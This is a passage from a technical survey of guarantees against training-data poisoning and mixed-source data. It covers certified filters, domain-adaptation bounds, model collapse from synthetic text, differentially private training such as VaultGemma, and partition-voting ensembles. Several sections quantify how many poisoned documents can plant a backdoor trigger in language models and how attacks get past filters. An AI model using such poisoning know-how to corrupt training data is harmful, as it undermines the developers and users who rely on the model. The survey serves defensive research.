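Ben-David and colleagues prove that every convex loss, meaning a bowl-shaped loss that is quick to minimise, has this weakness. They can still limit the learner's error if some classifier gets most examples right by a sufficient margin. Suppose that inputs have length at most 1, that the learner considers only weights of length at most W, and that one such classifier scores all but a share ρ of the examples correctly with a margin of at least 1. The largest possible hinge loss is then W + 1, and the learner's error rate on the mixture is at most (W+1)ρ. For the clean points at 0.2, W is 5 and the limit is 17.5%. For those at 0.02,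 W is 50 and the limit is 149%, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 100%.

No convex loss can improve this guarantee by more than a factor of two. Steeper losses have worse guarantees, which deteriorate at least with the square of W for the squared hinge loss and exponentially in W for the exponential loss.

A developer could limit W by penalising large weights, but the clean loss rises if the weights become too small to separate the classes. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, found that a stronger penalty can make a classifier more vulnerable, because the classifier becomes less able to fit the small poisoned part of the data.

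Another remedy is a loss that stops rising, such as the ramp loss, which follows the hinge loss up to a fixed height and then stays flat. According to *Rank-one convexification for quadratic optimization problems with step function penalties* (2025), such losses are more robust but can take prohibitively long to minimise, because they are not convex. Practitioners usually use local search instead, which can miss the true minimum. The gap between the loss it reaches and the minimum enters the bound as the optimisation error γ from the first section.

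### Certifying a filter

Filtering limits B without changing the loss. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang calculated how much a given filter protects against every possible attack. Their filters keep an example only if it lies close enough to the centre of its class. The "sphere" filter measures ordinary distance, and the "slab" filter measures distance only along the line joining the two class centres.

Let F be the set of examples that pass. The attacker can choose any poison from F, and there are far too many combinations to test one by one. A bound on all of them takes three steps:

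1. The trained classifier's loss on the clean data is at most its total loss on clean and poisoned data together, since no loss is negative.
2. Training minimises that total, so it is no higher than the total for any other classifier θ.
3. On each poisoned example, θ loses at most what it would lose on the worst point in F.

Dividing by the number of clean examples gives

clean loss of the trained classifier ≤ L(θ) + ρ/(1−ρ) × (θ's loss on the worst point in F),

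where L(θ) is θ's average loss on the clean data. This holds for every θ, so the defender can search for the one that makes the right-hand side smallest. The search is a convex problem. For a linear classifier, the worst point is simply the allowed example that lies furthest on the wrong side of the boundary.

Choosing θ = g gives the earlier bound, with B equal to g's loss on that worst point. A θ with a smaller weight can give a lower bound if its loss on the poison falls by enough to outweigh its higher clean loss. For the thousand clean points at ±0.02 and a filter that admits everything between −1 and 1, the bound is 1.53 with g, whose weight is 50, and 1.03 with a θ that scores every input zero. The attack in the table causes a clean loss of 1.02, so the second bound is almost exact.

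The search for θ also produces an attack, because the worst points it finds can be used as poison. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang found that this attack often does nearly as much damage as the certificate's upper bound. When the damage is close to the bound, the defender knows roughly how bad the worst attack on that dataset is.

The certificate assumes that the dataset is large enough for the average training loss to match the loss on fresh examples, and that outliers in the clean data have little effect on the classifier. The derivation above also takes F as fixed. In practice, a defender usually computes the class centres from data that already contain the poison, so the attacker can shift the filter as well as the classifier.

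As in the earlier bounds, only the ratio of poisoned to clean examples matters here, not the number of poisoned ones.

Two image datasets were resistant to poisoning even with simple filters, but the film reviews were not. One of the image datasets contains handwritten ones and sevens from MNIST, and the other, called Dogfish, contains photographs of dogs and fish.

### How much room a filter leaves

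Distance filters become weak in high dimensions. Suppose inputs have 10,000 features, each varying independently with a standard deviation of 1. A genuine example typically lies about 100 units from its class centre, but only about one unit away in any single direction. A sphere filter that keeps genuine examples must have a radius of at least 100. A poisoned example can then lie the full 100 units away in the one direction that matters to the classifier, and B grows in proportion. The slab filter prevents this along the line between the class centres, but the classifier may use a different direction.

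The damage also depends on how the clean data are arranged. Suya and colleagues prove a bound of the same form as the certificate with θ = g, and use it to explain why the same attacks work much better on some datasets than on others. They project the data onto the direction the clean classifier uses, then compare the distance between the class means with the spread within each class and with the range available to the poison. The figures below are for support vector machines with 3% added poison and no filter.

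| Dataset | Clean error | Largest rise found, in points | Separation ÷ spread | Separation ÷ poison range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1–7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| MNIST 6–9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult (census incomes) | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST 4–9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron spam | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Enron, boundary cases removed | 0.2% | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

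Error tends to rise less when the classes are well separated and the poison has a small range. The clean error rate is a poor guide to how much damage poisoning does. The Adult classifier is wrong on a fifth of its inputs and barely gets worse, while the cleaned-up Enron classifier is almost perfect and loses a third of its accuracy. The two ratios use only inputs that the clean classifier gets right, which matters mainly for Adult. These are correlations across seven datasets, but on MNIST 1–7 Suya and colleagues also changed one factor gradually while holding the other fixed, and the vulnerability changed gradually too.

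For one-dimensional Gaussian classes, the best possible attack can be calculated exactly. It needs only two distinct poisoned points, one at each end of the allowed range. If these points have enough loss to reverse the classifier, the resulting error is higher when the classes are well separated. For classes four standard deviations apart, a reversal raises the error from 2.3% to 97.7%. But good separation also makes a reversal harder, because the reversed classifier has a very high loss on the clean data.

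Suya and colleagues applied sphere and slab filters together to the Enron data. The filters cut the range available to the poison to roughly a tenth, but left the separation between the classes, relative to their spread, at 1.18. The attack still raised the error from 3.2% to 28.8%, compared with 2.9% to 34.8% without the filters. Limiting the poison's loss helped, but not nearly enough for classes that overlap this much. Koh and colleagues had already shown in 2018 that attacks designed with filters in mind can get past many kinds of filter, raising the error on the film reviews to 29% with the same 3% of added poison.

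### Wrong labels on ordinary inputs

An attacker who can only change labels is much weaker, because the inputs remain ordinary. Talwar (2020), in *On the Error Resistance of Hinge Loss Minimization*, explains the difference by how each bad example pulls on the weights. An example on the wrong side of the boundary pulls the weights along its own input vector. An attacker who writes the inputs can make all these pulls point the same way. Genuine high-dimensional inputs point in many directions, so their pulls mostly cancel. For 100,000 bad examples of length 1 in 10,000 dimensions, the combined pull is 100,000 if they are aligned, but only around 1,000 if the attacker has relabelled well-spread data.

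Talwar proves that the classifier stays accurate if this combined pull is small compared with the number of clean examples times the margin, and if few clean inputs are isolated from the rest. If the attacker can only change labels and the margin is at least a constant divided by √d in d dimensions, then some constant share of wrong labels has almost no effect. If the attacker also writes the inputs, the tolerable share is proportional to the margin.

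The clean error in this result can be far below ρ/(1−ρ), the floor that no deterministic learner can beat in general, because most inputs here have many clean neighbours whose labels the classifier can use. The example behind that floor put all the disputed labels on one rare input. *Efficient PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (Shen, 2024) extends the tolerance for a constant poisoned share to attackers who write the inputs, by giving suspicious examples less weight in the hinge loss.

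### Certificates since 2017

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang's argument requires a learner that reaches the minimum of its training loss, which nobody can verify for a neural network. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) instead tracks a lower and an upper limit for every parameter throughout training. At each step, the method calculates the most that a given number of altered examples could move the parameters, and widens the limits to match. If every model within the final limits gives the same correct answer to a test input, no permitted attack could have changed that answer.

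They tested this on a network that separates normal from abnormal retinal scans. They retrained only its last layer, in batches of 6,000 scans, half of them from a new disease class. The certified accuracy stayed above the network's accuracy without the new data until about 600 labels per batch were wrong. The limits can be very loose on small datasets. With 128 training points and one flipped label, the fast version took two seconds and gave parameter ranges 22 times as wide as those from an exact calculation, which took 54 minutes. On handwritten digits, voting methods that certify a number of poisoned examples gave stronger guarantees but required training 3,000 models.

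*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) removes the looseness for very small problems. It expresses the attacker's choices, every training step and the final test as one optimisation problem, whose solution gives the worst possible attack and the exact damage. With a linear classifier, hinge loss and 100 training points, the solver could prove within an hour that it had found the worst attack only for up to five flipped labels. For larger attacks it still gave a valid limit on the damage. The earlier step-by-step methods certified an accuracy of 0% in the same experiments.

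Better software is unlikely to remove this difficulty. Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) prove in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* that measuring a dataset's robustness to label changes aimed at one test input is NP-complete, even for linear classifiers. They instead compute upper and lower bounds on this robustness, and report that their method is fast enough in practice for many public datasets.

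In *Quantile-based Loss Filtering for Outlier-Robust Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Haddock, Ma and Rebrova (2026) filter the data during training instead of before it. Each step draws a random group of examples, sets aside those with the highest current loss and updates the model on one of the rest. They prove that the model converges to the clean solution however large the losses on the poison are, so their result does not depend on B. The proof requires a model that fits every clean example perfectly and groups more than twice as large as the total number of poisoned examples. With 750 poisoned reviews among 25,000 genuine ones, each update would require computing the loss on more than 1,500 reviews. If the groups are smaller, some consist mostly of poison, and the guarantee then depends on how often the method picks a poisoned example. In their experiments, which included the hinge loss,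 setting aside a moderate share usually worked better than always choosing the example with the lowest loss, because the model had often already learned that example and gained little from it.

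## Mixing in data from another source or from a model

Most developers who train on a mixture chose the second component themselves. A clothing shop with a few hundred labelled reviews of its own products may add thousands of book reviews to its training set. Nobody wrote the book reviews to mislead a classifier, so a bound that allows for every possible Q is usually far too pessimistic. A tighter bound has to account for how much the two sources differ.

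### Differences that a class of models can detect

In *A theory of learning from different domains* (2009), Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues prove such a bound for binary classifiers under the 0–1 loss. Their learner minimises (1−ρ)R_P + ρR_Q, where P is the distribution it will be tested on and Q is the other source. It can choose ρ freely by weighting one source's examples more heavily, so ρ need not equal Q's share of the examples.

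For any classifier h,

R_M(h) − R_P(h) = ρ(R_Q(h) − R_P(h)).

Two error rates differ by at most 1, so the gap between the mixture risk and the clean risk is never more than ρ. Ben-David and colleagues show that it is also at most

ρ(½d + λ).

The error of the best joint model, λ, is the smallest value of R_P(h) + R_Q(h) that any classifier in the class achieves. It is small when one classifier can do well on both sources.

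The discrepancy, ½d, depends only on the inputs, not the labels. It is the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers from the class, between how often the two disagree on inputs from P and how often they disagree on inputs from Q.

The proof compares h with the best joint model h*. On either source, the error rate of h differs from its rate of disagreement with h* by at most the error rate of h* on that source. These two differences add up to at most λ. The rates of disagreement on P and Q differ by at most ½d, which completes the bound.

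Suppose inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and each classifier outputs 1 above some threshold. Inputs from P are spread evenly, and their true threshold is 0.5. For Q, 60% of inputs fall in the lower half and 40% in the upper half, spread evenly within each, and the true threshold is 0.55. Two classifiers disagree only on inputs between their thresholds. The interval whose probability differs most between P and Q is the lower half, so ½d = 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. The best joint threshold is 0.5, which has an error rate of 0 on P and 4% on Q, so λ = 0.04. The gap is therefore at most 0.14ρ, about a seventh of the bare bound.

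The learner's excess error is at most 2ρ(½d + λ), because the gap bound applies once to the learned classifier and once to the best clean one.

| Source weight ρ | Worst-case limit ρ/(1−ρ) | Discrepancy limit | True excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.1% | 2.8% | 0 |
| 50% | 100% | 14% | 0 |
| 90% | 900% | 25.2% | 5% |

The discrepancy can be tiny even when the two sources share no inputs. If 1,000 points along the line are assigned alternately to P and Q, the density ratio is infinite or zero at every point, but every interval contains almost equal numbers of each, so ½d is only 0.002. For a large neural network, this advantage mostly disappears. If two networks can agree on every input from P and disagree on every input from Q, the discrepancy is 1 and the bare bound of ρ is at least as good. Reversed labels have the same effect through λ, because if Q is a copy of P with every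 label flipped, each classifier's error rates on P and Q add up to 1.

A developer can estimate the difference between the two sources' inputs without labels by training a classifier to tell the sources apart. If the best classifier is wrong 45% of the time on equal-sized samples from each source, the estimate is 1 − 2 × 0.45 = 0.1. This is only a lower limit on ½d, because ½d covers pairs of classifiers rather than single ones. Estimating λ requires labels from P, and Ben-David and colleagues assume that it is small in their experiments.

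### How much weight the other source deserves

More data reduce sampling noise, so a slightly wrong source can still be worth using. Ben-David and colleagues add a noise term to the bound and find the weight on data from Q that minimizes the total. If A is the discrepancy plus λ, and V is the VC dimension of the class, the best weight on Q is zero once there are about V/A² examples from P. Beyond that point, even unlimited data from Q would add more error through bias than they would remove by reducing noise.

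For a linear classifier with V = 1,601 and A = 0.715, the source data stops being useful at about 3,130 target examples. Halving A would quadruple that number. With 100,000 source examples available, the formula gives a best source weight of 92% for 1,000 target examples, 80% for 2,000 and 36% for 3,000. With 1,000 target examples, each one counts about eight times as much as a source example.

They tested this on Amazon reviews, with clothing as the target and books, DVDs, electronics and kitchenware as sources. The bound was far too loose to predict error rates, but its curve had much the same shape as the measured error. Sources more distant from clothing gave higher errors. With enough labelled clothing reviews, the best classifier was trained on those reviews alone.

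### Correcting for a known shift

A learner that knows how the training distribution differs from P can correct for it. Importance weighting multiplies the loss on each training example by the density ratio p/m. If long reviews make up 20% of the target inputs but 5% of the training data, each long review gets a weight of 4. The expected weighted loss then equals the clean risk for any model.

Importance weighting adds noise. *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* (Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, 2010) shows that the amount depends mainly on the average squared weight, which equals one plus the variance of the weights. In the main term of the paper's error bound, the effective sample size is the actual sample size divided by the average squared weight.

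When a fixed share 1−ρ of the training data is clean, the ratio of the clean density to the training density never exceeds 1/(1−ρ). If each example is weighted by this ratio, the average squared weight has the same bound, so the effective sample size is at least n(1−ρ), the expected number of clean examples. Even at ρ = 0.5, exact weights would remove all the bias and reduce the effective sample size by at most half. This is little help against an attacker, because a learner that knew the ratio would already know roughly which examples to distrust.

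Without a guaranteed clean share, the weights can have no upper limit. Cortes and colleagues consider training inputs with a standard deviation of 1 and target inputs with a standard deviation of 10, both centred on zero. An input at zero has a weight of 0.1. An input at 3.7, about the most extreme to expect among 5,000, has a weight of about 88, as much as 880 inputs at zero combined. A few such extreme inputs largely determine which model is learned.

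For Gaussians, the variance of the weights is finite only if the training standard deviation is more than about 0.71 times the target's. In a two-dimensional simulation, learning succeeded fairly quickly at a ratio of 0.75, but at 0.3 the error stayed near 50% even with 5,000 examples. Capping the largest weights is a common remedy, but it brings back some of the bias, and Cortes and colleagues warn that it doesn't always improve performance.

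### Model-written data and the error floor

Web pages now include a lot of text written by language models, and developers also generate training text on purpose. The damage that training on such data can do is usually called "model collapse". Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) claim in *Strong Model Collapse* that as little as 1% synthetic data can cause it, meaning that enlarging the training set further stops improving performance.

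Their main theorem is about linear regression. Real and synthetic examples have the same distribution of inputs, with D features each. Real labels equal w₁·x plus noise of variance σ², and synthetic labels equal w₂·x plus noise, which is taken here to have the same variance. The quality of the synthetic data is c², the average squared difference between w₁·x and w₂·x, so a smaller c² is better. When features are uncorrelated and n is much larger than D, the test error on real data is roughly

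(σ² + ρ(1−ρ)c²) D/n + ρ²c².

The first part is sampling noise and vanishes as n grows. The short version of the formula in the paper omits the ρ(1−ρ)c² in this part. The second part remains even with unlimited data, because least squares then fits the average label at each input, (1−ρ)w₁·x + ρw₂·x. This differs from the correct answer, w₁·x, by ρ(w₂−w₁)·x, whose average square is ρ²c².

This agrees with an error floor set by ρ, but the floor is much lower than the worst case. The basic guarantee allows an excess of up to c²ρ/(1−ρ) here, and an adversary can force a minimum error rate that is also proportional to ρ when ρ is small. When labels are merely mismatched, the floor is proportional to ρ². The following numbers are for c² = σ² = 1 and 100 features.

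| Synthetic share ρ | Guarantee c²ρ/(1−ρ) | Actual floor ρ²c² | Examples at which noise falls to the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0101 | 0.0001 | about 1,000,000 |
| 5% | 0.053 | 0.0025 | about 42,000 |
| 10% | 0.111 | 0.01 | about 11,000 |

So a 1% share of synthetic data keeps the error from falling to zero, but the floor is only a ten-thousandth of the label noise. "Collapse" is a strong word for this. If near-clean performance means an excess of at most 0.005, the floor stays within that limit up to a synthetic share of about 7%. If the number of synthetic examples stays fixed at k while n grows, the floor is k²c²/n², which shrinks faster than the sampling noise.

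The formula also shows when synthetic data help. Suppose c² is 0.1 and a developer adds synthetic examples to a fixed set of real ones. The additions reduce the error up to a synthetic share of about 9% with 10,000 real examples, and 0.9% with 100,000. A flawed source helps less when good data are plentiful, as in the theory for mixed sources.

Lowering the weight of the synthetic examples doesn't remove the error floor unless the weight goes to zero. Dohmatob and colleagues also analyse repeated rounds in which each model is trained partly on real data and then generates the synthetic data for the next. Repeating the process restores the normal rate of improvement, but in their simulations the result was worse than training on the real data alone.

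### What the experiments showed

Dohmatob and colleagues trained two-layer networks on MNIST digits, some with synthetic labels from another network. With a larger synthetic share, extra data reduced the error more slowly, and the error eventually levelled off. They also trained GPT-2 models, with 124 million parameters, on short children's stories mixed with stories from another GPT-2 model. Even moderate synthetic shares delayed the improvement from extra data. They expected the error to level off eventually here too, but the experiment showed a delay and no clear floor. Part of the delay may occur because a mixture of a given size contains fewer real stories.

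The density-ratio bound is a reason to doubt that language models have a large floor. Their usual loss on a document is −ln of its predicted probability. A model that has learned the mixture exactly assigns each document at least 1−ρ times its probability under P, so its average loss on real documents is at most ln(1/(1−ρ)) above the best possible. If half the training set is synthetic, that is 0.69 per document, or about 0.0014 per token in a document of 500 tokens. Real language models don't learn the mixture exactly and can exceed this bound, but the extra loss must come from limited data, limited capacity or imperfect training. In the regression problem, the squared error isn't bounded in this way, because it grows with c².

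### When real data accumulate

Much of the alarm about model collapse comes from setups in which each model trains only on the previous model's output. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that this is unrealistic, because new text adds to the old text on the internet instead of replacing it.

They compare the two cases in linear regression. The first model learns from T real examples, and each round adds T synthetic labels from the latest model, with fresh noise. If each new batch replaces the old data, the error after r rounds is

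r × σ²D/(T−D−1).

If the data accumulate, the multiplier is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/r² instead of r, and it never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The batch from round i is only 1/i of the data when it arrives, so its noise shifts the model 1/i as much and adds 1/i² as much squared error. With T = 10,000, D = 100 and σ² = 1, the error after ten rounds is 0.101 with replacement and 0.016 with accumulation, compared with 0.010 for the first model.

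After a hundred rounds, 99% of the accumulated data are synthetic and the clean factor 1/(1−ρ) is 100, yet the error is still less than 1.64 times its starting value. The mixing weight is a poor guide to the error here because the synthetic labels are so accurate. They come from a model whose own error is of order D/T, so a larger T improves them as well. Dohmatob and colleagues find an error floor, unlike Gerstgrasser and colleagues, because they keep c² fixed as the data grow.

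Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same pattern in language models with 9 to 125 million parameters, trained on short stories. The loss rose over the rounds with replacement and stayed level or fell with accumulation. Purely synthetic datasets of the same growing size still made the models worse, though more slowly, so larger datasets alone don't explain the difference. Larger language models wrote the "real" stories in these experiments and in those of Dohmatob and colleagues. For a model that generates faces, the error kept rising slowly even with accumulation, and details such as glasses disappeared.

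The two groups also mean different things by "collapse". Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, counted eight definitions in 28 papers. Gerstgrasser and colleagues mean an error that grows without limit over the rounds, while Dohmatob and colleagues mean one that stops falling as data grow. A model can avoid the first kind of collapse and still have the second. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that accumulation can leave the final model worse than one trained only on real data, and *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) proves that accumulation can't improve performance over the rounds. Schaeffer and colleagues consider the catastrophic predictions unrealistic but take seriously the loss of rare kinds of data, which may not show up in an average risk.

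### Which proportions are safe

The safe share of synthetic data depends on how good the data are. *Beyond Real Data* (2025) derives a U-shaped curve in which test error falls and then rises as the synthetic share increases. The lowest point depends on the distance between the real and synthetic distributions. For regression models that receive fresh real labels in every round, *Preventing Model Collapse Under Overparametrization* (2025) proves that the best weight on the real labels is always at least one half.

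*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment, which trained more than 1,000 language models with up to 3 billion parameters. The training data mixed web text with two kinds of synthetic text, web pages rephrased by a model and "textbooks" written by a model from scratch. For rephrased text, the best share settled at around 30%. At larger data budgets, a mixture with one-third rephrased text reached the same loss as pure web text 5 to 10 times faster. For textbooks, the best share was often below 5% in small training runs and rose with scale. Better generators helped only up to a point, and text from a model with 70 billion parameters was no better than text from one with 8 billion.

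Kang and colleagues present the results for rephrased text as evidence against strong model collapse, but I think the results show something narrower. The theorem assumes that the real part of the training data comes from the test distribution. Kang and colleagues trained on unfiltered web pages and tested on Wikipedia articles and 14 other collections of English text, so neither part of their mixture was a clean sample of P. A second imperfect source can easily help in that situation, which is the usual one for developers of language models. Their study also covers only one round of training and measures mainly loss.

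Two 2026 studies also support keeping a substantial share of real data. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* found that mixtures of web and synthetic text beat purely synthetic text for every prompt it tested, mostly because web text restored skills such as common-sense reasoning. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* found that models trained repeatedly on generated medical data lost less vocabulary when the share of real data was higher. Filtering out poor synthetic examples helped even when only 25% of the data were real.

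The source of synthetic data can matter more than its share of the training data. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) studies networks of models that learn from one another. A model collapses if its data can be traced back to a model with no stable source. A model trained entirely on synthetic data can avoid collapse if the model that generates the data has only stable sources.

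The order of the training examples also matters. Li and Zou (2026), in *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, study stochastic gradient descent, which updates the model after each example. If real and synthetic examples arrive in random order, the error again has a floor proportional to ρ²c². If all the synthetic examples come first, there is no such floor, whatever the synthetic share. Each update on real data then moves the model towards the real answer on average, so the synthetic data affect only where this second stage starts, and that influence fades as real examples arrive. In this order, synthetic data help if they leave the model closer to the real answer than an untrained model, after allowing for the noise they add and for which errors the real data are slowest to correct.

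## Guarantees counted in examples: private training and voting

A developer who mixes in a second source can choose its share of the data, but an attacker who posts web pages usually controls only the number of documents and doesn't know how large the final dataset will be. For a fixed number k of these documents, the mixture bound gets tighter on ordinary inputs as the dataset grows but weaker on inputs with a trigger. Two training methods give guarantees that depend on k instead of ρ and also cover triggered inputs. One adds noise during training, and the other trains many models on separate parts of the data and combines their predictions by vote.

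The examples below mostly use k = 250, roughly the number of poisoned documents that planted a backdoor in recent language-model experiments.

### A density ratio between trained models

Differential privacy is a limit on how much one training example can affect a model. It was designed to protect people's records, and it requires a learner with some randomness, so that a dataset D produces a probability distribution over models instead of a single one. A learner is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one example and any set S of models,

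P(model from D is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(model from D′ is in S) + δ.

When δ is zero, this bounds a density ratio, so no trained model is more than e^ε times as likely under one dataset as under the other. The density ratio in the mixture bound was over inputs rather than trained models.

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, turn the definition into a defence. Take any non-negative loss and any threshold a. If one example changes, the probability that the trained model's loss exceeds a grows by a factor of at most e^ε. The expected loss is the integral of these probabilities over all thresholds, so it grows by at most the same factor. An attacker who changes k examples moves through a chain of k datasets, each one example away from the last, and the factors multiply:

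expected loss after poisoning ≤ e^(kε) × expected loss without poisoning.

Ma and colleagues state the result as a lower bound on the attacker's cost function. Swapping the clean and poisoned datasets in that bound gives the version above.

The bound holds even when the loss has no upper limit, so it covers the hinge loss, for which the mixture guarantee fails. The loss can also be measured on any inputs. It could be the error rate on triggered inputs, or a score for the model that is 1 if a particular trigger works on it and 0 if not. The size of the dataset does not appear in the bound.

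| ε | Factor for 1 poisoned example | Factor for 250 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00038 | 1.0004 | 1.10 |
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 12.2 |
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 72 billion |
| 1 | 2.72 | 3.7 × 10^108 |

To keep the factor below 1.1 for 250 examples, ε must be below ln(1.1)/250, or about 0.00038. A factor of 12.2 is useful for rare events. If a cleanly trained model would obey the trigger with probability one in a million, the poisoned model would do so with probability at most about 12 in a million. But for an ordinary error rate of 9%, the same factor gives a bound of about 110%, which is vacuous because an error rate can't exceed 100%. At ε = 1, the bound for 250 examples is vacuous for any loss that matters.

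Ma and colleagues also attacked private linear models, and their attacks fell short of the theoretical limit. On 317 artificial data points, the attacks at ε = 0.1 grew stronger as the number of altered points rose from 20 to 100, and attacks at larger values of ε came closer to the limit. Ma and colleagues leave open whether the gap means that private learners are safer than the theory guarantees or only that better attacks exist.

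### A private language model

The usual way to train a neural network privately is DP-SGD, a version of stochastic gradient descent. At each step it draws a random batch, shortens any example's gradient that exceeds a fixed length to that length, and adds Gaussian noise to the sum. The shortening limits how much any one example can change the model in a step, and the noise hides most of the effect it still has.

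Google used this method to pretrain a language model with one billion parameters, which *VaultGemma* (2025) describes. Its guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10^−10. Here δ can't be ignored. For a loss between 0 and 1, each link in the chain multiplies the expected loss by at most e^ε and then adds at most δ. The later links multiply the earlier additions, so after k links

expected loss ≤ e^(kε) × clean expected loss + δ(e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

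This step needs a bounded loss, because otherwise the loss could be enormous on an event of probability δ. With VaultGemma's parameters, the bound becomes vacuous very quickly.

| Poisoned sequences | Factor e^(2k) | Added δ term | Bound if the clean probability is one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 0.0000000001 | 0.000007 |
| 3 | 403 | 0.000000007 | 0.0004 |
| 6 | 163,000 | 0.000003 | 0.16 |
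| 12 | 26 billion | 0.46 | Vacuous |
| 13 | 196 billion | 3.4 | Vacuous |
| 250 | 10^217 | 10^206 | Vacuous |

At 13 sequences, the δ term alone exceeds 1, so the bound gives no guarantee, even for behaviour a cleanly trained model would never show.

These are sequences of 1,024 tokens, not documents. According to *VaultGemma*, the training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, and packing could split a document across sequences. Each copy counts separately, so one short document could use seven links of the chain, which multiply to a factor of 1.2 million. Replacing a real sequence with a poisoned one counts as two changes, because the privacy calculation compares a sequence with a blank in its place. An inserted document may also push the text after it into different sequences, which would be more changes than the guarantee covers.

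Multiplying the factors link by link gives a pessimistic guarantee. *Privacy Amplification for Matrix Mechanisms* (2023) explains how to calculate a group's guarantee directly from the number of its members that happen to fall in each batch. VaultGemma's 13-trillion-token corpus makes about 12.7 billion sequences, and each batch contains about 518,000 of them, so only about 1% of batches would contain any of 250 poisoned sequences.

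A standard Gaussian approximation gives a rough idea of the improvement. It treats the clean and poisoned training runs as two bell curves, about 0.6 standard deviations apart for 13 poisoned sequences and about 12 apart for 250. With 13, a clean loss of 10% could rise to about 25%, whereas the bound in the table is vacuous. With 250, even the direct calculation guarantees almost nothing.

### What private training costs

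Even this level of privacy made VaultGemma noticeably worse. On TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, it scored 11.2%, compared with 39.8% for Gemma 3, a non-private model of the same size, and 6.0% for the larger GPT-2 from 2019. On an easy science test, VaultGemma scored 51.8%, Gemma 3 71.3% and GPT-2 51.1%. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) measured how many of the models' factual statements about AI topics were correct, and found averages of 43.2% for VaultGemma, 51.9% for Gemma 3 and 27.7% for GPT-2. Part of the gap to Gemma 3 comes from that model's newer architecture and training recipe. But an ε of 0.00038 would be over five thousand times smaller than VaultGemma's, and it is hard to see how a useful language model could be trained that way today.

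Fine-tuning, which continues the training of an existing model on a smaller dataset, is easier to make private. In *Amulet*, Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) fine-tuned a Llama model with three billion parameters to classify film-review sentences, some of them poisoned with a trigger. DP-SGD suppressed the backdoor when few examples were poisoned. It lowered accuracy by at most 2.0 percentage points at ε = 8 and 7.6 at ε = 1. At ε = 8 the theoretical factor for a single example is 2,981, so the guarantee can't explain much of this protection. The clipping and noise probably make rare patterns hard to learn, which a stronger attack might overcome. DP-SGD also increased both memory use and computing time by about half when *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) applied it to a model with eight billion parameters.

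### Voting

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) uses the same approach as the voting learner for targeted attacks, with N neural networks that each train on their own part of the data. A hash function, a fixed calculation on the example itself, decides which part an example goes to, so adding an example doesn't move any others and affects only one model. The training must also be deterministic, so Levine and Feizi sort the examples in each part and fix the random seed.

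The guarantee assumes the worst, namely that a single poisoned example gives the attacker full control of a model's vote. Suppose the winning answer has a votes and the runner-up b. Each poisoned example can move at most one vote from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. The answer therefore can't change if

a − b > 2k.

Guaranteeing a prediction against 250 poisoned examples requires a vote gap of at least 501, or 500 if the tie-breaking rule favours the winner. A gap of 501 requires 501 models if they all agree, and more if they don't.

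| Share of votes for the winner | Models needed if one rival gets the rest | Examples per model from a dataset of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 501 | 100 |
| 90% | about 630 | 80 |
| 75% | about 1,000 | 50 |
| 60% | about 2,500 | 20 |

Models trained on fewer examples make more mistakes and agree less often, so more models are needed. An attacker who rewrites an existing example removes it from one part of the training data and may insert the new version into another, so 250 rewritten examples can change 500 votes.

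The argument fixes the test input and varies only the training set, so it also applies to inputs with a trigger. If the gap on a triggered input is above 2k, a clean ensemble would have given the same answer. The defender can check the gap on the models they have, even if some are poisoned. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that this protects against a backdoor only if the trigger doesn't already fool the clean ensemble. A sticker that covers half a road sign could fool it without any poison.

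### Certified accuracy

Certified accuracy at k is the share of test inputs that the ensemble gets right and whose vote gap is too large for k poisoned examples to change the prediction. It is stricter than average error under attack because the attacker may choose a different set of poisoned examples for each test input.

Levine and Feizi report the number of changes at which certified accuracy falls to 50% on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a set of German traffic sign images. Adding or removing one image counts as one change.

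| Dataset | Models | Images per model | Average accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes certified for half the test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |
| GTSRB | 50 | 784 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
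| GTSRB | 100 | 392 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

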